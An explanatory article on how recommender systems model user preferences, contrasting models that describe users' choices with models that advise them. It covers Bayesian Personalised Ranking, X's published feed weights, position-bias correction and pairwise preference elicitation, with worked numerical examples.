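# Recommender systems that learn preferences: describing what users choose or advising what would serve them

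## What is the difference between describing a user and advising one?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a particular user. The items might be films on a streaming service, products in an online shop, posts in a social media feed, or vacancies on a job site. The software scores the available items using a model of the user and shows her the highest-scoring ones first, so she doesn't have to search a catalogue too long to read.

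Engineers can build the model to reproduce what the user tends to choose, or to estimate what she would have better reason to choose. The two often agree, but they differ when the user chooses badly by her own standards, because she is tired, misreads the price, or takes whatever is at the top of the list. A model built to reproduce her choices learns these bad ones along with the rest.

### Preferences, utility and choice

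Some terms from decision theory make the difference easier to state. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017), a review of how researchers model preferences, describes a person deciding what to plant in her garden. She compares vegetables by taste, price and how many meals they will provide. If she regards tomatoes as at least as good as beans, a theorist writes tomatoes ⪰ beans. Together, all such comparisons form her preference relation. She strictly prefers tomatoes if tomatoes ⪰ beans holds and the reverse does not, and she is indifferent if both hold.

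Theorists usually assume that this relation is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two vegetables, she ranks at least one as no worse than the other. It is transitive if tomatoes ⪰ leeks whenever tomatoes ⪰ beans and beans ⪰ leeks. Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that someone who knows her favourite among five objects doesn't need to rank the other four.

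Utility is a way of writing the ranking in numbers. A function $v$ represents the gardener's preferences if

$$x \succeq y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad v(x) \geq v(y).$$

Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for tomatoes, beans and leeks do this, and so do 300, 20 and 1. Only the order carries information. To get numbers whose differences mean something, theorists turn to choices under uncertainty, where an option's utility is the average over the ways things might turn out, weighted by probability:

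$$u(x) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, u_1(x(s)).$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world, $p(s)$ is its probability, $x(s)$ is what option $x$ leads to in that state, and $u_1$ is the utility of that result. Suppose tomatoes are worth 10 to the gardener in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, while beans are worth 6 in either. If the probability of a dry summer is 0.6, tomatoes have an expected utility of 6.4 and she should plant them. If it is 0.5, their expected utility is 5.5 and she should plant beans.

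The modern utility function only encodes a preference ordering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. It doesn't measure pleasure or welfare, though earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. The distinction matters for recommender systems because a number inferred from someone's clicks and a number for how well an item serves her can both be called "utility". Anyone who uses the word has to say where the number came from.

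A seed shop can learn about the gardener's preferences from what she buys or by asking her. Its sales records might show that she has bought courgettes but not beans three springs in a row, which is evidence of a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what a person does. If the shop asks her, she might report a different preference, called a stated preference, and say she would rather grow beans because half the courgettes end up as compost every August.

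Economists have largely not gone as far as Paul Samuelson, who suggested in 1938 defining preference through choice and dropping any reference to mental states. If a preference is instead a comparative judgement in someone's head, her purchases are only evidence of it and can mislead. Cailloux and Destercke propose a fairly demanding test, in which a person prefers one option to another if she feels drawn to it when she sees both, and if the attraction survives a reasonable stretch of time and irrelevant changes of context. A single purchase does not meet that test, because the gardener's taste for courgettes would also have to survive the shop moving the packets to another shelf.

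In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) draw the line between revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, and "normative preferences", her actual interests. They see no gap between the two when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice probably reveals some confusion about risk as well as a taste, since workers in surveys rate such stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. Asking people is one of six methods Beshears and colleagues discuss for identifying their actual interests, and they consider none of the six ideal. So the gardener's answer about beans may not reflect her actual interests either.

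### Two aims for a model

Cailloux and Destercke distinguish two approaches to modelling preferences. In the descriptive approach, the model should reflect observed behaviour. A researcher collects a sample of someone's choices, such as what he buys at his favourite food store, and looks for the model that best fits them. Alternatively, she asks him to compare some pairs of objects and then predicts his answers for the remaining pairs. The result is useful to anyone who needs to know what he will do next, such as a marketing department or a regulator.

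The normative approach models how the person ought to choose. According to Cailloux and Destercke, this "ought" may come from accepted external norms or from rules that the person himself accepts after careful thought. Either way, the model may recommend something other than what he has been observed to do.

Their example is a recruiter who wants to model his company's hiring procedure. He gathers data on past decisions and finds that they are biased, possibly unconsciously, against some socio-economic group. A descriptive model trained on this data would reproduce the bias and score well for it, because its purpose is to predict those decisions. If the recruiter wants a strategy free of the bias, he is, in their words, "actively trying to build a model contradicting empirical observations".

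A model meant to advise a recruiter should sometimes disagree with past hiring decisions, so its accuracy in predicting them can't settle whether it is a good model. Disagreement alone doesn't make it good either, since hiring by lottery would also contradict the data. The recruiter needs a standard from outside the data for deciding which of the old decisions to stop imitating.

The case also shows why the two sources of "ought" are worth keeping apart. A law against discrimination and the recruiter's own reflection could lead to the same hiring model. But if he saw the bias and didn't mind it, it would still be unlawful, while an approach based on his considered judgement would give no grounds for correcting it. The example differs from a shop or a video feed in that the recruiter's bias harms the applicants. When a recommender system advises a user about her own purchases, she is usually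 the one harmed by her own mistakes, so an outside norm that overrules her needs a different defence.

"Accepted after careful thinking" is vague, and Cailloux later tried to make the idea precise with the philosopher Yves Meinard. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018), they propose that advice should rest on the claims a person would find well-grounded after properly considering all the relevant arguments and counter-arguments. Suppose someone ranks option A above option B because A is better on three criteria and B on only one. He then hears that the criteria do not all deserve equal weight. If he thinks this defeats the first argument, that argument no longer supports the ranking. An argument is "decisive" for him if no other argument ever defeats it, whatever his mood and whatever else he has in mind at the time. The framework relies on his own reactions to judge arguments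 and uses no independent standard for which ones are good. No analyst ever knows all the relevant arguments, so much of the paper concerns what one can conclude from a partial list.

### Normative, prescriptive, constructive

The same terms have other meanings in the literature on decision aiding, the branch of operational research concerned with helping clients decide. In *On the concept of decision aiding process*, Tsoukiàs (2003) distinguishes four approaches rather than Cailloux and Destercke's two, and warns that other authors use the same names differently. His companion paper, *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, applies all four to the case of a patient with several possible diagnoses and several proposed treatments, each with uncertain outcomes.

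A normative analyst, in Tsoukiàs's sense, attaches a probability to each diagnosis, works out how much the patient values each outcome and recommends the treatment with the highest expected utility. The rules of rationality are fixed in advance, and a patient whose preferences break them should revise his preferences. A descriptive analyst looks at how people in similar circumstances have decided and applies the same strategy. A prescriptive analyst questions this patient to uncover the values he already has, without relying on axioms or other people's habits. She accepts that the resulting model will be valid only for him, here and now. A constructive analyst doubts that the patient has a clear problem yet. She works out both the problem and the solution with him, and they may discover that he needs a long holiday.

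Bernard Roy, who founded one of the main schools of multi-criteria decision aiding, uses different categories. In *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), he links prescribing to the search for norms through axioms, which is roughly what Tsoukiàs calls normative. Roy's constructivist path is meant to produce working hypotheses for making recommendations. A "prescriptive" model can therefore be the client's own or an imported one, depending on the author.

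Cailloux and Destercke avoid the problem by using "normative" to cover everything on the advising side, and the word has that broad sense below. A normative recommendation is advice based on how the user ought to choose, whether the standard comes from outside or from rules she would accept on reflection. A protective recommendation is a normative recommendation meant to shield her from her own predictable errors or from other people who exploit them.

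Tsoukiàs's patient also shows that a descriptive model can be used to give advice. "People in your position took this treatment" is a description, but the patient will hear it as a suggestion. A shop also gives advice when it ranks seeds by the probability that the gardener will buy them. The model only predicts what she will buy, and ranking by that prediction adds the premise that she ought to see those seeds first. Someone taking the normative approach would question that premise.

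### The argument for advising

Cailloux and Destercke apply these ideas to recommender systems in one paragraph of a review mostly about something else. They observe that recommender systems often take the descriptive approach. Their main claim is that descriptive approaches "will, by design, reflect our cognitive limitations". They add that these limitations are numerous and sometimes plainly conflict with what the person would do if she thought more carefully.

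The claim about design is the firmest part, since it follows from what a descriptive model is. Engineers judge such a model by how well it matches behaviour, and a purchase made in a moment of inattention is still behaviour. However, purely random slips tend to average out over a long record. If the gardener grabs the wrong packet once in fifty purchases, the mistake will barely affect the model. But systematic errors remain in the record, so if she always takes whatever is at eye level, a model with access to shelf positions will learn to predict that, and one without that data will represent her as fond of whichever vegetables the shop puts there.

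Descriptive models can still be useful to an adviser. One of the methods in Beshears and colleagues starts with a model of behaviour that explicitly includes people's mistakes, then adds assumptions about which of the estimated parameters should guide advice. An analyst might estimate both a saver's attitude to risk and her tendency to overweight the present, but base the advice only on the first. This method requires a good description of behaviour, but the advice becomes normative in the second step, when someone decides which parameters to leave out.

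Cailloux and Destercke write that a more normative approach to recommendation "might" help to provide sound advice, increase serendipity and "possibly" build trust, and that users "might" appreciate protection from merchants. They report no experiment in which a recommender system produced any of these benefits, and the four do not seem equally likely.

Sound advice comes closest to following from the definitions, but only if the system has a suitable standard and knows enough about the user to apply it. A system that misjudges what the gardener would want on reflection could easily give her worse recommendations than one that copies her habits.

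Serendipity here means coming across something welcome that one would not have looked for. Cailloux and Destercke do not explain how normative advice would produce more of it. Presumably they think a model of past choices keeps steering the user towards similar items, whereas a model of her reasons could recommend items she has never tried. That seems plausible, but a designer can also get variety by mixing unfamiliar items into an otherwise descriptive ranking, without any view about how the user ought to choose.

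Advising a user could increase or reduce her trust in a system. If she finds out that a system has been playing on her weaknesses, she has good reason to mistrust it, and Cailloux and Destercke mention avoiding mistrust as an alternative to building trust. But she may feel nagged by a system that withholds what she keeps choosing. Her reaction probably depends largely on whether she can see and accept the reasons. Cailloux and Meinard similarly write that when human analysts struggle to explain their recommendations, clients feel that the advice is imposed on them.

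The strongest argument for advising users is that it could protect them from merchants. Cailloux and Destercke borrow an old example in which the credit card lobby reportedly insisted that shops call a price difference a discount for cash, never a surcharge for cards. A descriptive system that learned from customers' responses to such labels would also learn the effect of the label, while a protective one would aim to give the same advice under both. It is less clear whether anyone would deploy a protective system, since the business that runs the recommender is often the merchant.

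## How does a recommender learn from what users do?

An online seed shop logs every page a customer opens and everything she buys. A typical entry holds an account number, a product number and a time. The shop has to use a few hundred of these entries to rank products for her next visit, including those she has never opened, which make up most of the catalogue.

In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) call such records implicit feedback, because the shop gathers them automatically and the customer never has to state her tastes. Nearly every website already has them, whereas explicit feedback, such as star ratings, requires some effort from the user. But implicit feedback contains only positive observations. The log shows that the gardener has bought courgettes, but if she has never bought kale, it doesn't show whether she dislikes kale or plans to buy some next spring.

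### Scores from vectors

Collaborative filtering fills the gaps with other customers' behaviour. If people who bought what the gardener bought also tended to buy leeks, then leeks are a reasonable guess for her. One common way of doing this is matrix factorisation. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, nearly all of it blank. The method gives each user $u$ a short vector of numbers $w_u$, gives each item $i$ a vector $h_i$ of the same length, and estimates the missing entry by multiplying the two:

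$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \langle w_u, h_i \rangle = \sum_{f=1}^{k} w_{uf}\, h_{if}.$$

The length $k$ is small. A shop with a million customers and 100,000 products has a table of 100 billion cells, but with $k = 50$ the model learns only 55 million numbers. That is too few to store the whole table, so the model has to capture patterns that many customers share.

No one assigns meanings to the numbers in advance. One number in a customer's vector might come to reflect how much they like quick-growing crops, while the matching number in each item's vector reflects how quickly that item grows. Rendle and colleagues say the vectors represent the user's unobserved taste and the item's unobserved properties. "Taste" is a loose term here, because the vector can capture any regularity in the log, including a habit of buying whatever is on offer.

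### Learning from pairs

Engineers could fill the blanks with zeros and train the model to predict 1 for everything a user has bought and 0 for everything else. Rendle and colleagues object that the items labelled 0 are the ones the shop wants to rank in future. A model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would score them all 0, so it couldn't rank them. The approach works only because engineers add penalties that stop the model from fitting the data so closely.

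Their alternative, Bayesian Personalised Ranking, trains on pairs. If a user has clicked item $i$ and not item $j$, the method assumes that she prefers $i$ to $j$. It infers nothing about two items she has clicked, or about two she hasn't. The model then turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$p(i >_u j) = \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

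Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the vectors that make the assumed preferences as probable as possible, by maximising

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}) - \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2.$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for all the user and item vectors, and the last term penalizes large values. There are too many pairs to go through at every step, so the algorithm repeatedly draws one at random and adjusts the vectors a little.

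To see one such adjustment, take a user with the vector (1, 0.5), item A with (0.8, 0.2) and item B with (0.3, 1.0). A's score is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90 and B's is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80, so A ranks first. Then the user clicks B. Leaving the penalty aside, the new user vector is

$$w_u + \alpha \,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\hat{x}_{uB} - \hat{x}_{uA})\bigr)\,(h_B - h_A),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, here 0.5. B was behind by 0.10, so the model had given only a 0.475 probability to the preference now attributed to her, which leaves a shortfall of 0.525. The difference between the item vectors is (−0.5, 0.8). Multiplying the three gives a change of about (−0.13, 0.21), and her vector becomes (0.87, 0.71). B now leads by 0.97 to 0.84.

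If the model had already given a high probability to her preferring B, the shortfall would have been close to zero and her vector would barely have moved. So the clicks the model rated least likely have the largest effect. That makes sense when her tastes have changed, but an accidental click, which is often one the model rated unlikely, can also move the vector further than an ordinary click. Later clicks will tend to push it back.

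The full algorithm also adjusts the item vectors in the same step. With the same step size, B's vector becomes about (0.56, 1.13) and A's about (0.54, 0.07). Suppose a second customer has the vector (1, 0) and hasn't clicked anything. Before the step, his scores were 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B. Now they are 0.54 for A and 0.56 for B, so B ranks first. Real systems take much smaller steps, but this is how one person's choices, including her mistakes, affect what another person is recommended.

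In Rendle and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way ranked items better than the same models trained by the standard methods. They also beat the best possible single ranking for all users. According to *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021), pairwise training later drew increasing praise for how well it picks the few items at the top of a list.

The method makes two assumptions that matter if we treat its scores as the user's preferences. It gives every item a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, whether or not her preferences are. Rendle and colleagues impose this deliberately, because a ranked list needs it. A gardener who can't compare an orchid with a sack of potatoes will still get a score for each. The method also assumes that a click reveals a preference. The training data contain nothing else to check that assumption against,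 so a better algorithm or a longer log would not test it.

### One score from several predictions

A feed records much more than purchases. Facebook (2021) describes how its News Feed predicts a viewer's reaction to each post from characteristics such as the type of post and the viewer's relationship to its author. If Juan often interacts with Saanvi and she posted a running video this morning, the model predicts a high probability that he will like it. If he has engaged more with videos than with photos, the model predicts a lower probability that he will like Wei's photo of a cocker spaniel, and the video appears above the photo.

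With several kinds of reaction, the platform needs a way of adding them up. X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, gives the formula for its "For You" feed in the documentation of its published code:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} \text{weight}_a \times P(a).$$

For each post, a model predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, clicking, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for unwelcome actions such as reporting.

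X published the weights themselves in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to send to someone. "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and a report −234. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), has a table taken from the code that lists 0.004 for viewing time. The table doesn't give a unit, so the example below assumes seconds. The predictions in the example are invented.

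| Prediction for this user | Weight | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Viewing time in seconds | 0.004 | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of a report | −234 | 0 | 0.001 |
| **Score** | | **0.13** | **0.07** |

Without the last prediction, the argument would score 0.30 and rank well above the photo, mostly because the user is likely to reply to it. The one-in-a-thousand chance that she reports it lowers its score enough to rank it below the photo.

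The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports it has already received. According to Antipov, X's developers added a note explaining this the day after the weights came out, because some readers had concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have much influence. If reports are a thousand times rarer, they lower the score on average by less than half as much as likes raise it.

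This makes it hard to tell from the weights what X values. According to a code comment cited by Foreground Digital, they reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick gives their own reading of successive releases, in which the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in a later release, and the weight for a like rose to 0.708. If that is right, the new weights moved posts up and down people's feeds during those months without any change in the people themselves.

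The predictions are descriptive, but the company chooses the weights based on which actions it wants more of. A platform could keep the same predictions and change the weights so that what users say about their feed counts for more. Pressing "not interested" is a kind of stated preference, and X does weight it heavily, although the formula includes only a prediction of whether the user would press it. The resulting score doesn't measure whether ranking by it is good for users.

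### What large systems now run

X's recommender also starts by multiplying vectors. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the system fetches the posts whose vectors have the largest product with hers. The main difference from the seed shop's model is that X's network computes her vector from her recent activity, while the shop stores her vector and adjusts it after each click.

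A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then predicts the 15 actions for each remaining post. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. As history, it uses the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The newsletter writer helloai says in *x just open sourced its algorithm* that the previous system relied on hundreds of features engineers had designed by hand. X claims to have removed all of them.

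Some hand-written rules still apply after the model runs. Antipov describes a factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a factor that halves with each further post by the same author until it reaches a floor of 0.25. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the company's release leaves out the models that predict whether a post breaks X's rules.

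X's transformer is designed to score each post independently of the other candidates in the batch. But a user sees posts next to each other, and may click a dull one because its neighbours were worse. The model has to attribute that click to the post and to the user's history.

*LazFormer* (2026) describes a transformer that ranks products on the homepage of a large e-commerce platform using long records of each customer's behaviour. In a two-week A/B test against the old system, the transformer increased product page views by 5.21%, orders by 3.38% and the total value of goods sold by 9.85%. However, processing longer histories with a deeper network reduced the number of requests each machine could handle by 12.1%.

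The value of sales rose much faster than the number of orders, so the average order must have grown by about 6%. Customers may have found better things and been glad to pay for them, or they may have been steered towards more expensive ones. The platform would see the same increase either way, and a model trained on the new purchases would treat both as successes.

A generative recommender finds candidates by generating codes for them. Engineers give each item a code made of a few tokens, chosen so that similar items have similar codes. The model takes the codes of items a user has engaged with and generates the code of an item the user might want next, much as a language model continues a sentence. *TGR* (2026) describes BARGE, a system of this kind at the Chinese internet company Tencent. For each request, BARGE keeps extending the most probable partial codes until it has 50 complete ones,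 then retrieves 10 items for each code. Removing duplicates leaves about 480 candidates.

Tencent tried BARGE on 6% of its traffic for two weeks. Compared with the existing system, the click-through rate rose by 0.60%, the number of users who clicked anything by 1.34% and total reading time by 1.70%. The company then rolled it out to everyone except a group of users kept without it to measure its long-term effect. The long-term gains were larger and steadier than those in the two-week test.

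In September and October 2026, engineers at Alibaba's wholesale marketplace 1688 tested HERO, an improved version of the site's generative recommender. HERO is "distilled", meaning it was trained to imitate other models, called teachers. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that HERO raised sales value by 3.4% over the older generative system (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%) and by 25.3% over a traditional recommender. The second comparison is less informative about the effect of generation itself, because the two systems differ in many other ways, and the engineers offer it only as a broad reference. HERO also showed users more of the catalogue's rarely seen products, and users clicked on a larger share of them.

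Unlike BARGE, which predicts codes for articles, Amazon's *T-REX* (2026) generates a sequence of grocery categories for a customer's basket, choosing from 280. In a test that randomly assigned customers, the lift in sales was about 23% larger than the typical lift from Amazon's recommenders, which is a much smaller claim than a 23% rise in sales.

The companies ran these tests on their own systems and have little reason to publish tests that failed. Still, random assignment makes the direction of the results fairly believable. They show that newer models are better at getting people to click, read and buy. This could be because the models have become better at serving users' interests or better at finding their weaknesses.

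### Correcting for what users saw

In the worked example, the user clicked B and the model moved her away from A. Suppose she never saw A because it was on the fourth page of results. Bayesian Personalised Ranking would make the same update, and A would score lower for her because of its placement rather than her preferences.

The log contains reactions only to the items the system showed, which engineers call exposure bias. Position bias is the same problem within a single list, where people look at the top more than the bottom, so the top items collect more clicks. Both biases can reinforce themselves, because items with more clicks rank higher the next time and more people see them.

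The usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting. It starts from the assumption that a user clicks an item if she examines it and finds it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{examined}).$$

The probability that a customer examines an item is the item's propensity. Dividing the click rate by the propensity gives the item's relevance. Suppose 1,000 customers visit the seed shop. All of them examine the first item and 300 click it, so its relevance is 0.30. Only 200 examine the second item, which is further down the page, and 100 click it. Its raw click rate is 0.10, which makes it look a third as good as the first. But its propensity is 0.20, so each click counts as 1/0.20 = 5 clicks. Its relevance is therefore 500/1,000 = 0.50, which is higher than the first item's, so the shop should swap the two.

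To estimate the propensities, the shop can shuffle the list for a small share of visitors. The same item then appears in different positions, and any systematic difference in its click rate comes from the position. Those visitors get a somewhat worse list.

The correction becomes unreliable when propensities are very low. If only 1% of visitors examine an item, every click on it counts as 100, and a few accidental clicks can send it to the top. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason, which brings back some of the bias. An item that nobody has seen has no clicks to reweight, so the shop can only learn about it by showing it to someone.

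X's published code has more direct ways of handling exposure. Antipov describes a boost that moves new posts with few views from little-known authors to around 15th or 16th place in the feed so that some people will see them. He also reports that X counts a person's negative reaction to a post in ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so mass reports from a group that got the link in a chat shouldn't have the same effect.

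"Relevance" in this calculation means the probability that someone who looks at the item clicks it, for whatever reason. Suppose the second item is a packet of tomato seeds with a notice reading "only 3 left", and that only 20% of those who looked would have clicked without the notice. Inverse-propensity weighting still gives 0.50, because the weight depends only on who saw the packet. The estimate would be the same if all 1,000 customers looked at it, since every weight would be 1 and 500 of them would click.

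The shop could measure the notice's effect by showing it to some customers and not to others. It would then have to decide whether to rank by the figure with the notice, 0.50, or the figure without it, 0.20. If there really are three packets left, the notice is useful information and the higher figure may be the right one. But the lower figure is surely closer to what customers want if the shop prints the notice on everything. The shop can't settle this from click data, because the choice depends on which influences on a customer ought to count.

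Even for position, the correction is only partial. Some customers click the first item because they trust the shop's ordering. Position then affects whether they click an item as well as whether they look at it, and dividing by the propensity removes only the effect on looking.

Mick describes how X tries to take account of why people react. The company labels posts that seem to push users to reply, share or click. According to its description of the label for replies, predicted replies no longer count towards the post's rank. Mick couldn't confirm that the last switch for this was on, since it isn't in the public code. If it is on, someone at X has decided that a reply to "tell me your favourite in the comments" is worse evidence than other replies. That seems reasonable, but it is X's own judgement and wasn't learned from the data.

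### Users who are still learning

All these methods treat the user's tastes as settled. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption. They argue that someone on TikTok or Yelp can't know in advance how much she would enjoy every option, and has to find out by trying what the system recommends.

In one model, the system recommends one of $K$ options at a time and the user accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, she learns how good it was on that occasion, but the system sees only that she accepted. For each option, she keeps a running average of her experiences and a confidence interval around it, which tends to narrow as she tries the option more often. She rejects an option only when its whole interval lies below another option's interval.

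Suppose again that the gardener is choosing vegetables. After two summers she rates courgettes at 6 out of 10 and beans at 7, each give or take 2. The intervals overlap, so she accepts either. After many more summers her ratings are still 6 and 7, but now give or take 0.2. The intervals no longer overlap, and she turns courgettes down. Her early purchases were a way of finding out about courgettes, and a shop would have been wrong to treat those purchases as evidence of a settled taste.

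The system learns more from a user's rejections than from her acceptances, since she rejects an option only once she is confident that another is better. Yao and colleagues use this fact in a two-phase algorithm. In the first phase, the system recommends each option until she rejects it, then moves on to the next. It keeps cycling through the options until she has accepted enough recommendations to have well-informed views. In the second phase, it keeps recommending whichever remaining option she has accepted least often, and drops an option for good once she rejects it. The last option left is the system's answer. An option here is best understood as a category, such as cookery videos, so the user isn't watching the same clip over and over.

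They prove that this finds her best option with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after a number of recommendations that grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If the system could see how much she enjoyed each item, rather than only what she accepts, the number would grow only with $\log(1/\delta)$. Reducing the chance of error from 10% to 0.1% multiplies $1/\delta$ by 100 but $\log(1/\delta)$ by only 3.

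The result holds for a user whose only problem is inexperience. Her enjoyment accurately measures how good an option is for her, and she tracks it correctly, so in the long run her choices match her interests. A person who always falls for "only 3 left" messages doesn't fit the model, because more experience with tomato seeds won't necessarily stop her from falling for them.

*Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) studies users who start out knowing more than the recommender. Its example is a navigation app used by drivers who know their own neighbourhood. The app has traffic data, and the drivers know which streets are dangerous. Local drivers avoid a dangerous street, so it is often empty, and a naive app would recommend it because it is empty. When a local driver ignores the recommendation, the app can infer that it has misjudged the street, even if no accident has happened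 there.

This works only if drivers sometimes ignore the app's advice. Once the app is moderately good, drivers expect its traffic information to outweigh its mistakes about the streets, so they follow it blindly and their choices reveal nothing about what they know. Komiyama and Noda prove that if the app always recommends the route it estimates to be better, the expected number of drivers needed for the next improvement grows exponentially with the quality of the information it already has. The same could happen in a shop if customers buy the first item because it is listed first, since the shop's log would then record its own recommendations.

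The proposed remedy is to let the app say it is unsure when two routes look about equally good. The driver then has to use his own knowledge, and his choice shows the app whether it was overrating one of the routes. In one simulation, adding this third message cut the total loss to drivers by 99%. Once the app has learned the area well, it rarely sends this message, so most drivers still get a definite recommendation.

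## How does a recommender learn by asking users to compare two options?

When someone opens an account at the seed shop, the shop has no record of her to learn from. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. The shop can show her its best-sellers and wait for her to click, or it can ask her some questions first.

People use rating scales differently, so if a recommender asks customers to rate a few vegetables out of ten, one customer's 7 may be another's 5. In *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, Boroomand and Wright (2025) also point out that a model can predict ratings closely and still get the order wrong. Suppose a user rates one film 4.32 and another 4.24, and the model predicts 4.27 and 4.30. Both predictions are within 0.06 of the user's ratings, but the model puts the wrong film first.

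A pairwise query asks a user which of two options she prefers, such as tomatoes or beans, instead of asking her to rate each one on a scale. Boroomand and Wright cite earlier studies in which people made such judgements faster than they gave ratings, and the judgements were about 20% more stable over time.

*Choice-based preference elicitation to reduce the cold start problem* (Fink, 2025) compared four ways of asking new users of a leisure app about their interests. Among the 382 people who finished the survey, ratings produced the most accurate profiles. Swiping was the easiest method but the least accurate. Questions with two options were fairly quick and accurate, but they had the lowest completion rate of the four, so if a shop replaces ratings with pairs, fewer customers may finish its questions.

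### From answers to scores

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so most systems model the probability of each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a positive score $\theta$ and sets

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

If the gardener's scores are 3 for tomatoes, 2 for beans and 1 for leeks, she picks tomatoes over beans with probability 3/5. Scores of 300, 200 and 100 would give the same predictions, but 300, 20 and 1 would not, even though the order is the same. The ratios now matter because they determine how likely she is to pick one option over another.

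Writing $s = \ln \theta$ turns the formula into $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, which Bayesian Personalised Ranking uses for clicks. The data differ, though, because a user who answers a pairwise query has been shown both options, while a user who clicked B may never have seen A.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks her favourite from the whole list, then her favourite from what remains, and so on:

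$$P(\pi) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\theta_{\pi_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \theta_{\pi_j}}.$$

The gardener ranks tomatoes first with probability 3/6 and then beans ahead of leeks with probability 2/3, so the full ranking has probability 1/3. If she picks only one item from a menu of more than two, the first factor alone gives the probability of her choice.

Incomplete preferences are a problem for comparisons too. If the gardener can't rank the orchid against the sack of potatoes but has to choose, she may pick each about half the time. The model will then give them equal scores, just as it would if she liked them equally. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to offer a "can't say" button and record when people press it.

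### What a question is worth

The system starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each kind of user the newcomer might be. It chooses two options for the user to compare, records which one the user picks, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then it asks again or makes a recommendation.

Suppose the shop sells two starter boxes, X with vegetables and Y with flowers, and each new customer is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Type 1 customers value X at 10 and Y at 4. Type 2 customers value X at 3 and Y at 8. Assume these utilities come from what earlier customers reported after a season of growing, not from what they bought.

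The shop asks customers, "X or Y?" Some people misread the question or don't yet know what suits them, so type 1 customers answer "X" with probability 0.9 and type 2 customers with probability 0.2. This means 55% of customers answer "X", since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Of those, 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, are type 1.

| | Before asking | After "X" | After "Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of type 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
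| Expected value of box X | 6.5 | 8.73 | 3.78 |
| Expected value of box Y | 6.0 | 4.73 | 7.56 |

If the shop doesn't ask, it should recommend X, which is worth 6.5 on average. If it asks, it should recommend whichever box the customer names, which is worth 0.55 × 8.73 + 0.45 × 7.56 = 8.2 on average. The question therefore adds 1.7, and the shop should ask it if the time and annoyance of answering take away less than that from the customer, measured on the same scale. If customers never answered wrongly, the recommendation would be worth 9 on average and the question would add 2.5.

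In general, the expected value of a query with possible answers $a$ is

$$\sum_{a} P(a)\, \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid a] \;-\; \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x)].$$

A question's value depends on whether an answer could change the recommendation. Suppose type 2 customers value Y at only 3.5. After the answer "Y", box X is still worth 3.78 and box Y only 3.56, so the shop recommends X whatever the customer replies. The question therefore has no value, even though the shop learns a good deal from the answer about the customer's type.

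Many systems choose questions by how much information the answers would provide. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy (a measure of uncertainty). Lindley proposed expected information gain in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). The shop starts with one bit of uncertainty about the customer's type and has 0.60 bits left on average after her answer, so the question gains 0.40 bits. The gain is still 0.40 bits when type 2 values Y at 3.5, even though the answer then makes no difference to the recommendation.

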